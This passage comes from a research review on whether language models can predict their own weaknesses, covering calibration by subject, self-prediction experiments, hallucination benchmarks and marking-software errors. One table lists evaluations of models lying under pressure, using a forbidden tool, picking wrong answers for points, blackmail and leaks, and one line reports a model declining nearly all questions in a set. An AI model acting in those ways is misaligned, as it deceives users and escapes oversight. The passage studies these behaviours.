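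But confidence fell by almost the same amount, from 85.7 to 77.9, on the questions that Opus 4.5 now got right. Among these 80 questions, the newer model was still slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. It may therefore have become better at recognizing questions that are hard for Opus models, rather than at recognizing its own mistakes. The clerk benefits either way, because low-confidence answers are more often wrong, but the improvement is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the label suggests.

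### Recall and reasoning

Dividing questions by subject may be the wrong approach. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 tasks in eight fields, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence and six other things from 1 to 10. Three concerned competence (the effort the task took, the model's understanding of it, and its ability), and three came from research on human emotion (pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to goals). The researchers used the ratings only as signals and did not claim that models feel effort.

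Confidence was seldom the best predictor of failure. For the proprietary models, the best rating's AUROC was higher than confidence's by 10.1 percentage points on standard tasks and 6.7 points on hard ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best of seven ratings, chosen after seeing the results, will usually beat any one rating chosen in advance. Still, effort was most often the best predictor. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues added each rating to a statistical model that already used confidence, effort generally improved the predictions most, and the ratings of emotion added almost nothing.

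The main figures also pool questions from all eight fields, so part of effort's advantage could come from effort being higher on harder tasks, which is the pooling problem described earlier. When the researchers scored the fields separately, effort still performed best most often. However, each field mixes two to five tasks, so pooling could still explain some of the advantage.

The rating that best predicted failure followed no clear pattern by field, but it did follow one by the type of thinking the 38 tasks required. On reasoning tasks, effort was usually the best predictor. On tasks that mainly involved recall or recognition, confidence and ability were each the best predictor more often than effort. This makes intuitive sense, because retrieving a wrong date takes no more work than retrieving a right one, while a long struggle with a proof suggests that the attempt may fail.

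Failures were also easier to predict on recall tasks than on multi-step reasoning tasks, even with the best rating for each. Across all tasks, difficulty made no significant difference to how predictable failures were. Among the reasoning tasks, failures were easier to predict on the easier ones, but the type of reasoning (mathematical or causal, for example) did not matter.

The sorting is uncertain because the three language models that assigned the labels agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). "Factual knowledge", "fast thinking" and "retrieval" also cover many of the same tasks, so agreement between the five schemes is not independent confirmation. The conclusion does fit the low AUROC for formal reasoning in the Atlas, which a different team measured on different questions.

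Rating effort before the attempt helped some models much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of hard questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it got 35.2% of the questions it answered right if it first reflected on its confidence, 39.4% if it reflected on effort, and 41.5% if it reflected on confidence, effort and ability together. GPT-5.2 mini got 45.6% right when it reflected on confidence and 45.7% when it reflected on effort. Developers would have to test the method on the model they use before relying on it.

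### Different topics within recall

The contrast between recall and reasoning can't explain differences among questions that all require recall. In the token-probability study described earlier, Cacioli also scored each of the four small models by topic on 5,000 trivia questions. Each score is again the share of uncertainty about whether an answer was correct that token probabilities removed.

| Topic | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Base | Gemma-2-9B |
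|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
| Sports | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Science and technology had the lowest score for all four models. Confidence was more than twice as informative on pop culture as on science for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, but only modestly more informative for Llama-3-8B-Base.

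Natural science was also near the bottom of the Atlas, although the two studies used different questions, models and signals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Science's low rank on both signals is therefore modest evidence that scientific questions themselves are part of the cause.

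*Pinocchio* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an outside judge, a system trained to estimate whether other models' answers are right. Its AUROC ranged from 0.616 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.995 on LiveBench. Across benchmarks, AUROC had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.045). So wrong answers are easier to tell from right ones on some sets of questions, whoever is judging. A low AUROC on one skill doesn't necessarily mean that the model is especially bad at assessing itself on that skill.

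### Thirty-seven programming languages

Programming languages are closer to being separate skills than exam subjects are, because a programmer can be fluent in one without knowing another. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Mistral 7B, on 90 to 1,000 multiple-choice questions about each of 37 languages. It measured overconfidence as average stated confidence minus accuracy.

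Models were more overconfident in languages where they did badly, typically rare ones such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon. In Python and JavaScript, they were well calibrated or even underconfident. The paper reports correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between overconfidence and three rankings of how rare each language is. A user who moves from Python to Prolog would therefore see the error rate rise more than the model's confidence falls.

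This result concerns the level of confidence, not AUROC, so it does not show whether a model's doubtful Prolog answers are wrong more often than its confident ones. The pattern can also arise without anything peculiar to unskilled models. A model that gives 85% confidence for every language will be 5 points underconfident where its accuracy is 90% and 35 points overconfident where it is 50%. (Psychologists dispute how much of the Dunning-Kruger effect in people has a similar statistical origin.) Whatever the cause, users face the same practical problem, because the model's confidence does not change with its skill.

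The paper's plots of confidence and accuracy by language are better evidence than its correlation tables. The tables give identical correlations between performance and overestimation for languages and for models, down to a p-value of 1.797 × 10⁻⁸. A rank correlation of 0.775 gives about that p-value with 37 languages but would give roughly 0.07 with six models, so the row for models looks like a copying error. The tables also define overestimation differently, as stated confidence minus a score derived from asking the model which of two questions it was surer of. By that definition, overestimation increases with performance, which is the opposite of the paper's headline finding.

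Some models are overconfident or underconfident across all types of question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four question types. Applying a single correction to its stated confidence would help such a model more than it would help a model that is underconfident about Python but overconfident about Prolog.

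### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked 20 models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it and whether they would bet on it, rather than asking for a numerical confidence rating. The 524 questions came in six sets based on psychology experiments, covering skills such as learning invented words, interpreting other people's beliefs, and comparing magnitudes. For five of the sets, the main score was the share of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. A score near zero means the model withdrew right and wrong answers at about the same rate, so its withdrawals don't help users identify errors.

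Only eight of the 20 models behaved consistently across the six sets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, scoring 8.3 percentage points on learning and 93.0 on executive function, the control of attention and habit. GLM-5 scored 0 on one set and 59.1 on the set about other people's beliefs.

These figures rest on very few mistakes. Sonnet got two of the 88 executive-function questions wrong, an accuracy of 97.7%. Withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones would give exactly 93.0 points. On the 98 learning questions, its score matches withdrawing two of 13 wrong answers and six of 85 right ones. The 85-point difference therefore reflects withdrawing two of two wrong answers in one field and two of 13 in the other, and it was selected as the most extreme case among 20 models. GLM-5's 59.1 likewise matches withdrawing three of five wrong answers. The battery does not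 show that either model monitors itself better in one field than in another.

Cacioli later reanalysed the data in the second version of *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), testing whether each model's decisions to keep or withdraw answers contained any information about correctness. They measurably did for 15 of the 20 models. The result was uncertain for four, and the last model, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew 95% of its right answers. When he repeated the analysis on random halves of the questions, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Since the verdicts were this unstable on half the battery, they are unlikely to be reliable on a single set of about 90 questions.

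The quality of a model's confidence also varied a lot with how the model expressed it. Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B passed the test on keeping and withdrawing, but their stated confidence on exam questions had AUROCs of only 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking did not pass the test, but their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.745 to 0.769. Across the 20 models, how well decisions to keep or withdraw tracked correctness was unrelated to how well stated confidence did (rank correlation −0.07). The two tests used different questions as well as different formats, so the mismatch can't be attributed to format alone.

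A dataset released in 2024 by Daniel Yang, Yao-Hung Hubert Tsai and Makoto Yamada allows a cleaner comparison, because it covers the same 11 models and ten benchmarks under 17 prompts. Cacioli found that a confidence of 90 or more was useless as a sign of correctness in 19% to 60% of the combinations of model and benchmark, depending on the prompt. A comparison of two skills can therefore be misleading if the researchers asked for confidence differently for each. A few models had uninformative confidence however the skills were divided. With a simple prompt, the AUROC of Qwen1.5-7B did not exceed 0.508 on any of the ten benchmarks.

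The confidence threshold for checking answers matters too. In the Atlas, the median model gave at least 90% confidence on 91% of the questions. Checking only answers below 50% confidence would catch almost none of the mistakes of most models, on any subject. A threshold between 90% and 95% separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance for 28 or 29 of the 33 models.

### Findings that came from the software

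Several of the largest differences in the first versions of these papers came from the programs that marked the answers and extracted the confidence, rather than from the models themselves.

The token-probability study's original marker often missed correct names inside longer sentences. The repaired marker accepts an answer if the right words appear together anywhere in it, and its agreement with human judges rose from 76% to 86%. Under the repaired marker, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose 13.3 points to 56.0%, but its confidence fell from the most informative among the four models to the third most informative. One likely reason for this fall is that token probability varies with an answer's length and wording, so it could predict both the marker's mistakes and the model's.

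Cacioli withdrew the claim that higher accuracy goes with less informative confidence. Cacioli also withdrew the claim that arts and literature was the best topic for every model, because the earlier version's table omitted pop culture and sports. In a further sample, human judges accepted 18.4% of the answers that the repaired marker rejected, and this rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. The ranking of topics could shift again if the marker's remaining mistakes are more common in some topics than in others.

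In the battery paper, Cacioli reported that the most accurate models tended to withdraw their mistakes least reliably, and cited the token-probability study as independent support. That study's result has since been withdrawn, so it no longer supports the finding. The battery paper also reports a correlation of only 0.16 between accuracy and the main score, which is close to no relationship.

In the Atlas, the problem was that the program filled in a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find one in a model's reply. This happened on 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The first version of the Atlas reported an AUROC of 0.530 for the model and described its poor monitoring as a distinct kind of failure. On the 518 usable replies, the AUROC is 0.800.

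A short calculation shows how the default lowered the published AUROC to near chance. About 35% of the replies contained a real confidence, so both answers had one in about 0.35² = 12% of pairs. The AUROC for these pairs was about 0.8. Pairs with two defaults always tie, which counts as half. In pairs with one default, the real confidence was nearly always above 50, whether the answer was right or wrong, so these pairs also average out to about half. The overall result is 0.12 × 0.8 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.54, close to the published 0.530. The default's share of replies also varied by subject, from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so it would have distorted comparisons between subjects too.

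The third case, DeepSeek-R1, declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the battery's free-text set. The program recorded each refusal as a wrong answer that the model had kept and bet on. As a result, R1's confidence appeared severely inverted in the first version of the analysis, high when the model was wrong and low when it was right. In the five remaining sets, R1 made six errors in 452 answers and withdrew all six. It also withdrew nearly all of its right answers, so six errors are too few to show whether it is more likely to withdraw an answer when it is wrong.

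The free-text set also had marking errors. For example, the marker rejected the golden ratio when a model gave it as a formula instead of by name. Of the 168 answers marked wrong, 83 were right by one recount and 73 by a stricter one. Cacioli has dropped this set from the corrected analysis. When he published the correction in November 2026, the battery paper still contained the old figures, and he said he would revise it.

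Cacioli found these mistakes because he had kept the data and reran the analyses, with Claude as a reviewer. Most of the other studies here have had no comparable audit. Their figures may be just as sensitive to how answers are marked, particularly where questions are open-ended and a model makes only a few errors on each skill.

### Knowledge benchmarks and system cards

Benchmarks that penalise wrong guesses offer another view of how models handle the limits of their knowledge in different fields. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to 36 models, without access to tools. The topics fall under business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The models had instructions to answer only if they were confident. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a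 company that tests AI models, and they use two scores:

Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and abstaining counts as zero. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get fully right, so it comes closer than the index to measuring self-knowledge.

At the launch in November 2025, no model led in every field. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

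A model can lead on the index by answering more questions correctly or by giving fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 39% of all the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, for an index of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%, for an index of about −6. Their scores are close even though Haiku abstained on most of the questions it did not answer correctly, while GPT-5 gave wrong answers to most of its own. The model with the highest index in a field is therefore not necessarily the best at identifying which questions it would get wrong there.

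The best scores have risen a great deal since then, mainly through gains in knowledge. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an index of 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Fable 5.1 also had the highest accuracy, 67%. Together, its two scores imply that it answered about 24% of questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of those it did not get right. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5.1's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, came first on the index and had the greatest breadth across fields and programming languages, but ranked only 15th at avoiding hallucinations.

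Artificial Analysis also publishes charts by field and by programming language, but it scales the scores within each column. A model with a dark green cell for law is among the best at law, but it may be no more reliable in law than in health, where its cell might be pale only because its competitors do better. Comparing one model's self-knowledge across fields would require its hallucination rate in each field.

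System cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's tests, have begun to cover abstention too. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The net score would be the same whether the extra wrong answers were spread evenly across subjects or concentrated in a few. An accounting office that relies on the model to abstain rather than state a tax rule incorrectly would need the counts of right, wrong and withheld answers for tax questions alone.

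## Can a model say which skills it is weak at?

A language model can barely pick out the subjects where it does badly when it is given only a description of each subject. Its predictions improve when it can see the test questions, but they then fit other models' results about as well as its own. The main evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves*, where Blandfort and Pawar used accuracy by exam subject as one of nine evaluations.

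### Predicting accuracy subject by subject

Blandfort and Pawar tested 12 systems from six labs. Six of the systems were small or mid-sized models, and the other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Every system answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects. The researchers used 34 subjects to choose prompts and settings, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the other 23 subjects once.

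The systems predicted their own accuracy in several ways. In the simplest, a system read a description of the test and the subject, then estimated how many of 100 such questions it would get right. In another, it saw the 20 actual questions one at a time and gave its chance of answering each one correctly. The average of those 20 chances was its prediction for the subject. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy over the 23 subjects, averaged over the 12 systems.

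| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Description of the subject | +0.06 |
| Description, asked about capable AI systems in general | +0.10 |
| Description, asked which of two subjects the model would do better at | +0.29 |
| The model's measured accuracy on other subjects | +0.10 |
| The 20 questions | +0.43 |
| The 20 questions, asked about capable AI systems in general | +0.40 |
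| Other models' predictions about themselves from the 20 questions, averaged | +0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | +0.83 |

A correlation of 0.06 means that the subjects a model rated lowest were hardly more likely than the rest to be its worst. Models did better when comparing two subjects than when estimating a percentage, possibly because relative judgments are easier. But the comparison had no generic version, so its result of 0.29 may reflect knowledge of which subjects are hard for any model.

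Most of the improvement came from seeing the questions. In a side test on the six smaller models, fully explaining how the test worked raised the correlation from 0.09 to 0.17, while showing the models the questions raised it to 0.32.

With only 23 subjects, a useless predictor's correlation would average zero, with a standard error of about 0.21. Averaging over the 12 systems reduces this error less than averaging independent results would, because the same subjects tend to be hard for all of them. On the 34 subjects used for tuning, the six smaller models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 when based on a description and 0.38 when based on the questions. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but in both sets of subjects the questions helped much more than a description, and other models' measured accuracy predicted performance better than either.

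Predicting accuracy also requires more than predicting which answer the model will give, because the answer key determines whether that answer is right. A model can correctly predict that it will choose option B but fail to predict that B is wrong.

### Taking the model out of the question

When the model could see the questions, its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" were nearly as accurate as its predictions about itself (0.40 versus 0.43). Across all nine evaluations, the predictions about agents in general were slightly more accurate, but the difference was well within chance.

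The original generic prompt still described the situation to the model as "you", so the model might have answered by imagining itself in that situation. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the description in the third person and varied only the subject of the final question. On five evaluations with the six smaller models, the correlation was 0.37 when the question was about the model itself and 0.38 when it was about AI systems in general.

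In the second-person version, the two wordings' predictions for individual exam questions had a correlation of only 0.44. Asking the model about itself could therefore have added self-knowledge in some places and removed general knowledge in others. To test this, the researchers subtracted each generic prediction from the matching self-prediction. The difference did not track how the model's own results departed from the average of other models in any of the four versions they tried.

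The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's accuracy at 0.62, compared with 0.43 for the model's own predictions. Part of that gap probably comes from averaging, which cancels out errors that differ between models. A fairer test compares one model's predictions with the accuracy of one other model. That correlation was 0.40, only 0.03 lower than the correlation between a model's predictions and its own accuracy. The difference had been 0.17 on the tuning subjects, and Blandfort and Pawar had expected it to hold. They report this as one of three expectations that failed in the final test.

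They also asked the six smaller models about one another by name. From a description alone, the models predicted their own accuracy about as well as one another's (average correlations of 0.16 and 0.15). All five other models predicted Llama 3.3's pattern of strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 compared with its own 0.07.

When the models could see the questions, their predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.41 when they were about themselves and 0.21 when they were about another named model. This difference looked like self-knowledge, but the predictions about other models correlated better with the predictor's own accuracy (0.28). Reading a question seems to start some of the processing a model would use to answer it, which affects the prediction whichever model it is about. That would be a kind of information about itself, which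 introspection experiments try to isolate, but the model does not treat it as information about itself.

A record of past results did not help much either. Models given their own measured accuracy on other subjects reached only 0.10 on the new ones. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.19 with the same records. When the smaller models were also given one another's records on five evaluations, they used their own no better than the others'.

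### Why only 4% of the variation is specific to one model

To estimate how much room self-knowledge has to beat general knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar calculate how much of the variation between subjects is specific to one model:

Model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's measured accuracies and the average of other models' accuracies. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the error in the measured accuracies. With 20 questions per subject, the standard error is large, about 9 percentage points at 80% accuracy.

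To find c, the researchers treated each measured accuracy as the true one and simulated two fresh tests of every subject. They correlated the two sets of results and took the square root, because noise affects both simulated tests but would affect only the measured results in a comparison with perfect predictions. They dropped any combination of model and evaluation where the correlation between the simulated tests was below 0.5. All 12 systems met this threshold on exam subjects.

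The model-specific share for exam subjects was about 0.04. Together with the correlation of 0.83, this implies a ceiling of roughly 0.85. Someone who knew only how other models had done would score 0.83, so a model's perfect knowledge of itself could add only about 0.02.

The near tie between the self-question and the generic question is therefore weak evidence about whether models have self-knowledge, because even a model with plenty of it could hardly have scored better on the self-question than on the generic one. The low scores are much more informative. A model that knew its own accuracy in each subject, from whatever source, would score about 0.85, but these models scored 0.06 from a description and 0.43 from the questions. They mostly lacked knowledge of which subjects are hard for language models in general.

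Models share many strengths and weaknesses partly because some subjects are harder than others. A model's accuracy on a subject also depends on its overall ability and on whatever these two factors don't explain. The correlation ignores overall ability, since a model that is ten points better at everything has the same pattern of strong and weak subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026), which analyses answers from an archived public leaderboard, finds that models good in one MMLU subject are generally good in the others. Some subjects are also easy for nearly all models. For example, every marketing question got a correct answer from more than half of the models.

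The 4% estimate of the model-specific share is probably too low, however. All the models answered the same 20 questions per subject. If the chemistry questions happened to be unusually hard, every model would do worse on chemistry, and the other models' average would reflect that. The simulation treats these chance differences in difficulty as unpredictable noise, so its ceiling is too low. With a ceiling of 0.95, the model-specific share would be 24%, and with no noise it would be 31%. Blandfort and Pawar use their estimates to rank the evaluations and warn against reading the estimates as exact amounts.

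The share may also be larger for skills that differ from each other more than exam subjects do. On Google's test of easy problems, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon were within a point of each other on mathematics but 20 points apart on vision. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) reports that models' relative strengths differ between teaching, caregiving and diet. Its statistical test shows that these differences are real but doesn't measure how large they are compared with the difficulty that models share.

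### The other eight evaluations

Models differ more in how they behave than in which exam subjects they find hard, so self-knowledge should be easier to detect in the remaining evaluations. In the table, "test material" means the exact questions or situations the researchers used to measure the model.

| What the model predicted | Description only | Test material | Test material, generic question | Other models' measured rates |
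|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by exam subject | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.40 | +0.83 |
| Giving up a right answer when a user objects | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
| Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.89 |
| Favouring some demographic groups | −0.11 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.31 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +0.46 |
| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.73 |
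| Breaking an airline's booking policy | +0.01 | +0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Handing a customer over to a human | +0.08 | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.38 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.53 |

Demographic bias is the most informative case because about 76% of the reliable variation there is specific to one model. Perfect knowledge of the shared pattern would reach only about half the noise ceiling, so self-knowledge could have improved a model's predictions a lot. Yet the self-question and the generic question both scored 0.26.

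The self-question did better on both airline evaluations, where the model-specific shares are also high (about 97% and 69%). But each of those correlations is calculated from seven situations, so the standard error for a single model is about 0.4. The models also saw only the opening of each customer conversation, so a poor prediction may be due to the difficulty of predicting how a long exchange will go.

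There is weak evidence that a model's predictions reflect more than shared knowledge. After controlling for other models' measured rates, predictions based on the test material had a partial correlation of 0.12 with the model's own behaviour (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20). Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and from abandoning correct answers. It could also reflect general knowledge that the other models' results didn't capture.

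The leading models' predictions from a description were not detectably better than those of the smaller models. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them fairly, the leading models were ahead by 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Self-ratings that flatter

Correlation doesn't show whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and here the wording did make a difference.

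When given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 percentage points on average and that of AI systems in general by 15. When they could see the questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by 7 points and that of AI systems in general by 5. Asking models about themselves rather than about AI systems in general therefore raised the predicted accuracy by 7 points with the description and by 2 with the questions.

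On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the same change lowered the rate predicted from a description by 15 points and the rate predicted with the test material by 9 points. Both shifts made the predictions more flattering. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, and they give no margin of error for exam subjects alone, so the 2-point difference in particular could be chance.

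Asking a model about AI systems in general, instead of about itself, removes much of the bias in its predictions of harmful behaviour. But for exam subjects described in words, the model's rating of itself was more accurate, because its estimate for AI systems in general was even further below the true score.

### Training a model on its own record

Ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own results, so perhaps it never learned to. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four open models to do this (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek V4 Flash). They first measured how often each model answered yes to questions in 151 categories. Each training example then showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer yes to. The correct reply was the model's measured rate.

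They tested the result on 40 categories held out of training. They based the score on how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" instead of "no", because this tendency varies a lot between models. The correlation between predicted and actual tendencies rose for all four models: from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama, from 0.76 to 0.95 for Gemma, from 0.76 to 0.85 for Qwen and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek.

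However, training also changed the behaviour the models were learning to predict. Qwen's predictions after training fitted its behaviour before training (0.95) better than its behaviour afterwards (0.85), so it had partly learned to predict its old behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say the same about Llama, whose behaviour changed the most, but in their table Llama's predictions fit its behaviour after training (0.93) better than its behaviour before (0.74).

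Very little of this carried over to exam subjects. When models predicted from a description, the correlation fell in all five reported before-and-after comparisons, usually by a small amount. Some of these comparisons used a variant in which models learned how they differ from a typical model. When the models could see the questions, the correlation rose in four comparisons and fell in two, with changes between −0.18 and +0.29.

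Gains on other evaluations need a further check. After training, Gemma's predictions of its own demographic bias improved by 0.41. But other models' measured bias also predicted Gemma's better, by 0.12, so the training had made Gemma more typical. Subtracting this leaves a gain of about 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. The same subtraction leaves only 0.09 for Llama.

A second kind of training used 30,000 examples in which the model predicted a feature, such as the second word, of its next reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new prompts rose from 46% to 74%, while its average correlation for predictions from a description went from 0.18 to 0.19. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the computation behind a reply already contains the reply's features, so training only has to connect them to the prediction. They think no single computation contains a success rate over many questions,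 and a model can at best memorise it. They did not look inside the models to test this hypothesis.

The experiment shows that learning about its own yes-or-no answers doesn't teach a model whether it is weak at chemistry or law. None of the training used a model's accuracy by subject, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning its accuracy on hundreds of subjects would help a model predict its accuracy on a new one.

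Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) got somewhat broader gains in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* by using reinforcement learning to reward a model for each accurate prediction. Their benchmark has nine kinds of prediction, including whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's answer and how likely the model is to answer a question correctly. They score each model against a simple rule based only on the model's overall rates. If a model changes its answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but earns no credit.

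By that standard, current models have some skill but make basic mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would use at least one of a list of common functions, but only one of its five attempts did. Training improved the overall score in three families of open models, with some improvement on kinds of prediction left out of the training. But Zeng and colleagues tested the gains across models and found no consistent sign that they came from a model's special access to its own workings. The models' predictions were about single prompts, so they don't show whether the trained models could name the skills they are weak at.

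### Rating one's own skill at forecasting

Exam questions take the same form in every subject, and models may be better at telling more varied tasks apart. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 31 data tables, covering topics such as flight delays, credit risk, hospital deaths and poisonous mushrooms. Each model read up to 1,000 rows from each table, written out in words, and gave the probability of a yes-or-no outcome for each row.

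Skill was measured by AUROC, which here shows how well the model's predictions separated rows where the outcome occurred from rows where it did not. GPT-4o's AUROC ranged from 0.49 for predicting whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days to 0.996 on the mushroom task. A model that knew its strengths could therefore have reported large differences between tasks.

Each model rated its skill from a description of the data and the outcome, without seeing any rows. It predicted its score and also rated itself on scales of 1 to 5 and 0 to 1. The three weaker models' ratings had little or no relation to their actual skill. GPT-4o's ratings had some relation, and the paper suggests that stronger models may be better at anticipating their own performance.

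Four models are too few to establish that, and none of them was asked about AI systems in general. GPT-4o may only have known that some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Across the 31 tables, GPT-4o-mini's scores accounted for half of the variation in Llama's, so a good sense of general difficulty would have helped a lot with the predictions. Still, that leaves more room for models to differ than the exam subjects did.

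The spread of a model's forecasts was a better guide to its skill than its self-rating. It accounted for about 61% of the variation in skill between tables for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama. If a model gives nearly the same probability for every row, it has probably found nothing in the data to tell cases apart. Measuring the spread requires a sample of real cases but not the correct answers. There were clear exceptions, in which a model made varied forecasts but did badly.

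Another result raises doubts about rating skills by broad subject at all. The researchers created 285 more tasks by hiding other columns in the same tables and asking the models to predict them. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's skill was between tables, and the other 81% was between tasks within the same table. So even a perfectly accurate rating of its skill on "hospital data" would be a poor guide to how well it predicts any one column.

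Much of the variation within a table arose because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. When the researchers divided each score by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the same data, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%. Models seem better suited to some subjects than to others, but a user who needs the error rate on one task also has to account for that task's difficulty. For the accounting office, this means asking about reading totals from photographed receipts rather than about "bookkeeping".

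### Ranking tasks by confidence

Researchers can also estimate a model's success on a whole task by averaging its confidence on individual questions, without asking it for a rating. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz did this in *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) for three small Qwen models on seven multiple-choice tasks, calculating confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options.

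They then compared this estimate with a more direct one. They tested the model on a few questions with known answers and used its accuracy on those to predict its accuracy on the rest of the task. All figures except the rank correlation are average errors in percentage points.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between confidence and accuracy over the seven tasks | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
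| Error of average confidence | 32.8 | 23.5 | 5.9 |
| Error from 1 labelled question | 39.9 | 34.3 | 26.3 |
| Error from 4 labelled questions | 17.6 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| Error from 16 labelled questions | 8.9 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Error from 64 labelled questions | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |

Qwen3-4B was better calibrated than Qwen3-1.7B, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better within tasks, but it was slightly worse at ranking the tasks. This can happen because lowering an overconfident model's confidence by the same amount on every task improves its calibration without changing the order of the tasks.

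The difference is weak evidence about these two models. With only seven tasks, swapping two neighbouring ones in the ranking can move the correlation from 0.68 to 0.61, and neither correlation is significantly different from zero at the 5% level. The newest model, Qwen3.5-4B, did best on both calibration and ranking. Cho and colleagues do show that good calibration and correct ranking don't always go together, so someone who wants to know a model's weakest task can't take good calibration as proof that the ranking is right.

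Labelled questions were a more dependable way to identify weak skills. Four were enough to beat average confidence for the two badly calibrated models. For Qwen3.5-4B, 16 were not quite enough, but 64 were. The errors were close to what chance alone would produce, which is about 0.8 standard errors on average.

Self-predictions look poor compared with testing even a few cases. Across the nine evaluations in Blandfort and Pawar's study, predictions missed the measured rate by an average of 25 percentage points when based on a description and 23 when based on the exact test material. Testing four cases gives an average error of at most 21 points, whatever the true rate is. If the office's assistant misreads 30% of receipts, a clerk who checks 16 receipts will misestimate that rate by about 9 points on average, and one who checks 64 will be off by about 5.

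## Do models hold information about their failures that they do not state?

Language models hold some information about when they will fail that they do not state, at least on factual questions. A simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity often predicts which of these questions the model will get wrong much better than the model's stated confidence does. However, most of this information seems to be about how hard a question is for models in general, and classifiers trained on factual questions have worked poorly on multi-step mathematics.

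### How researchers train a probe

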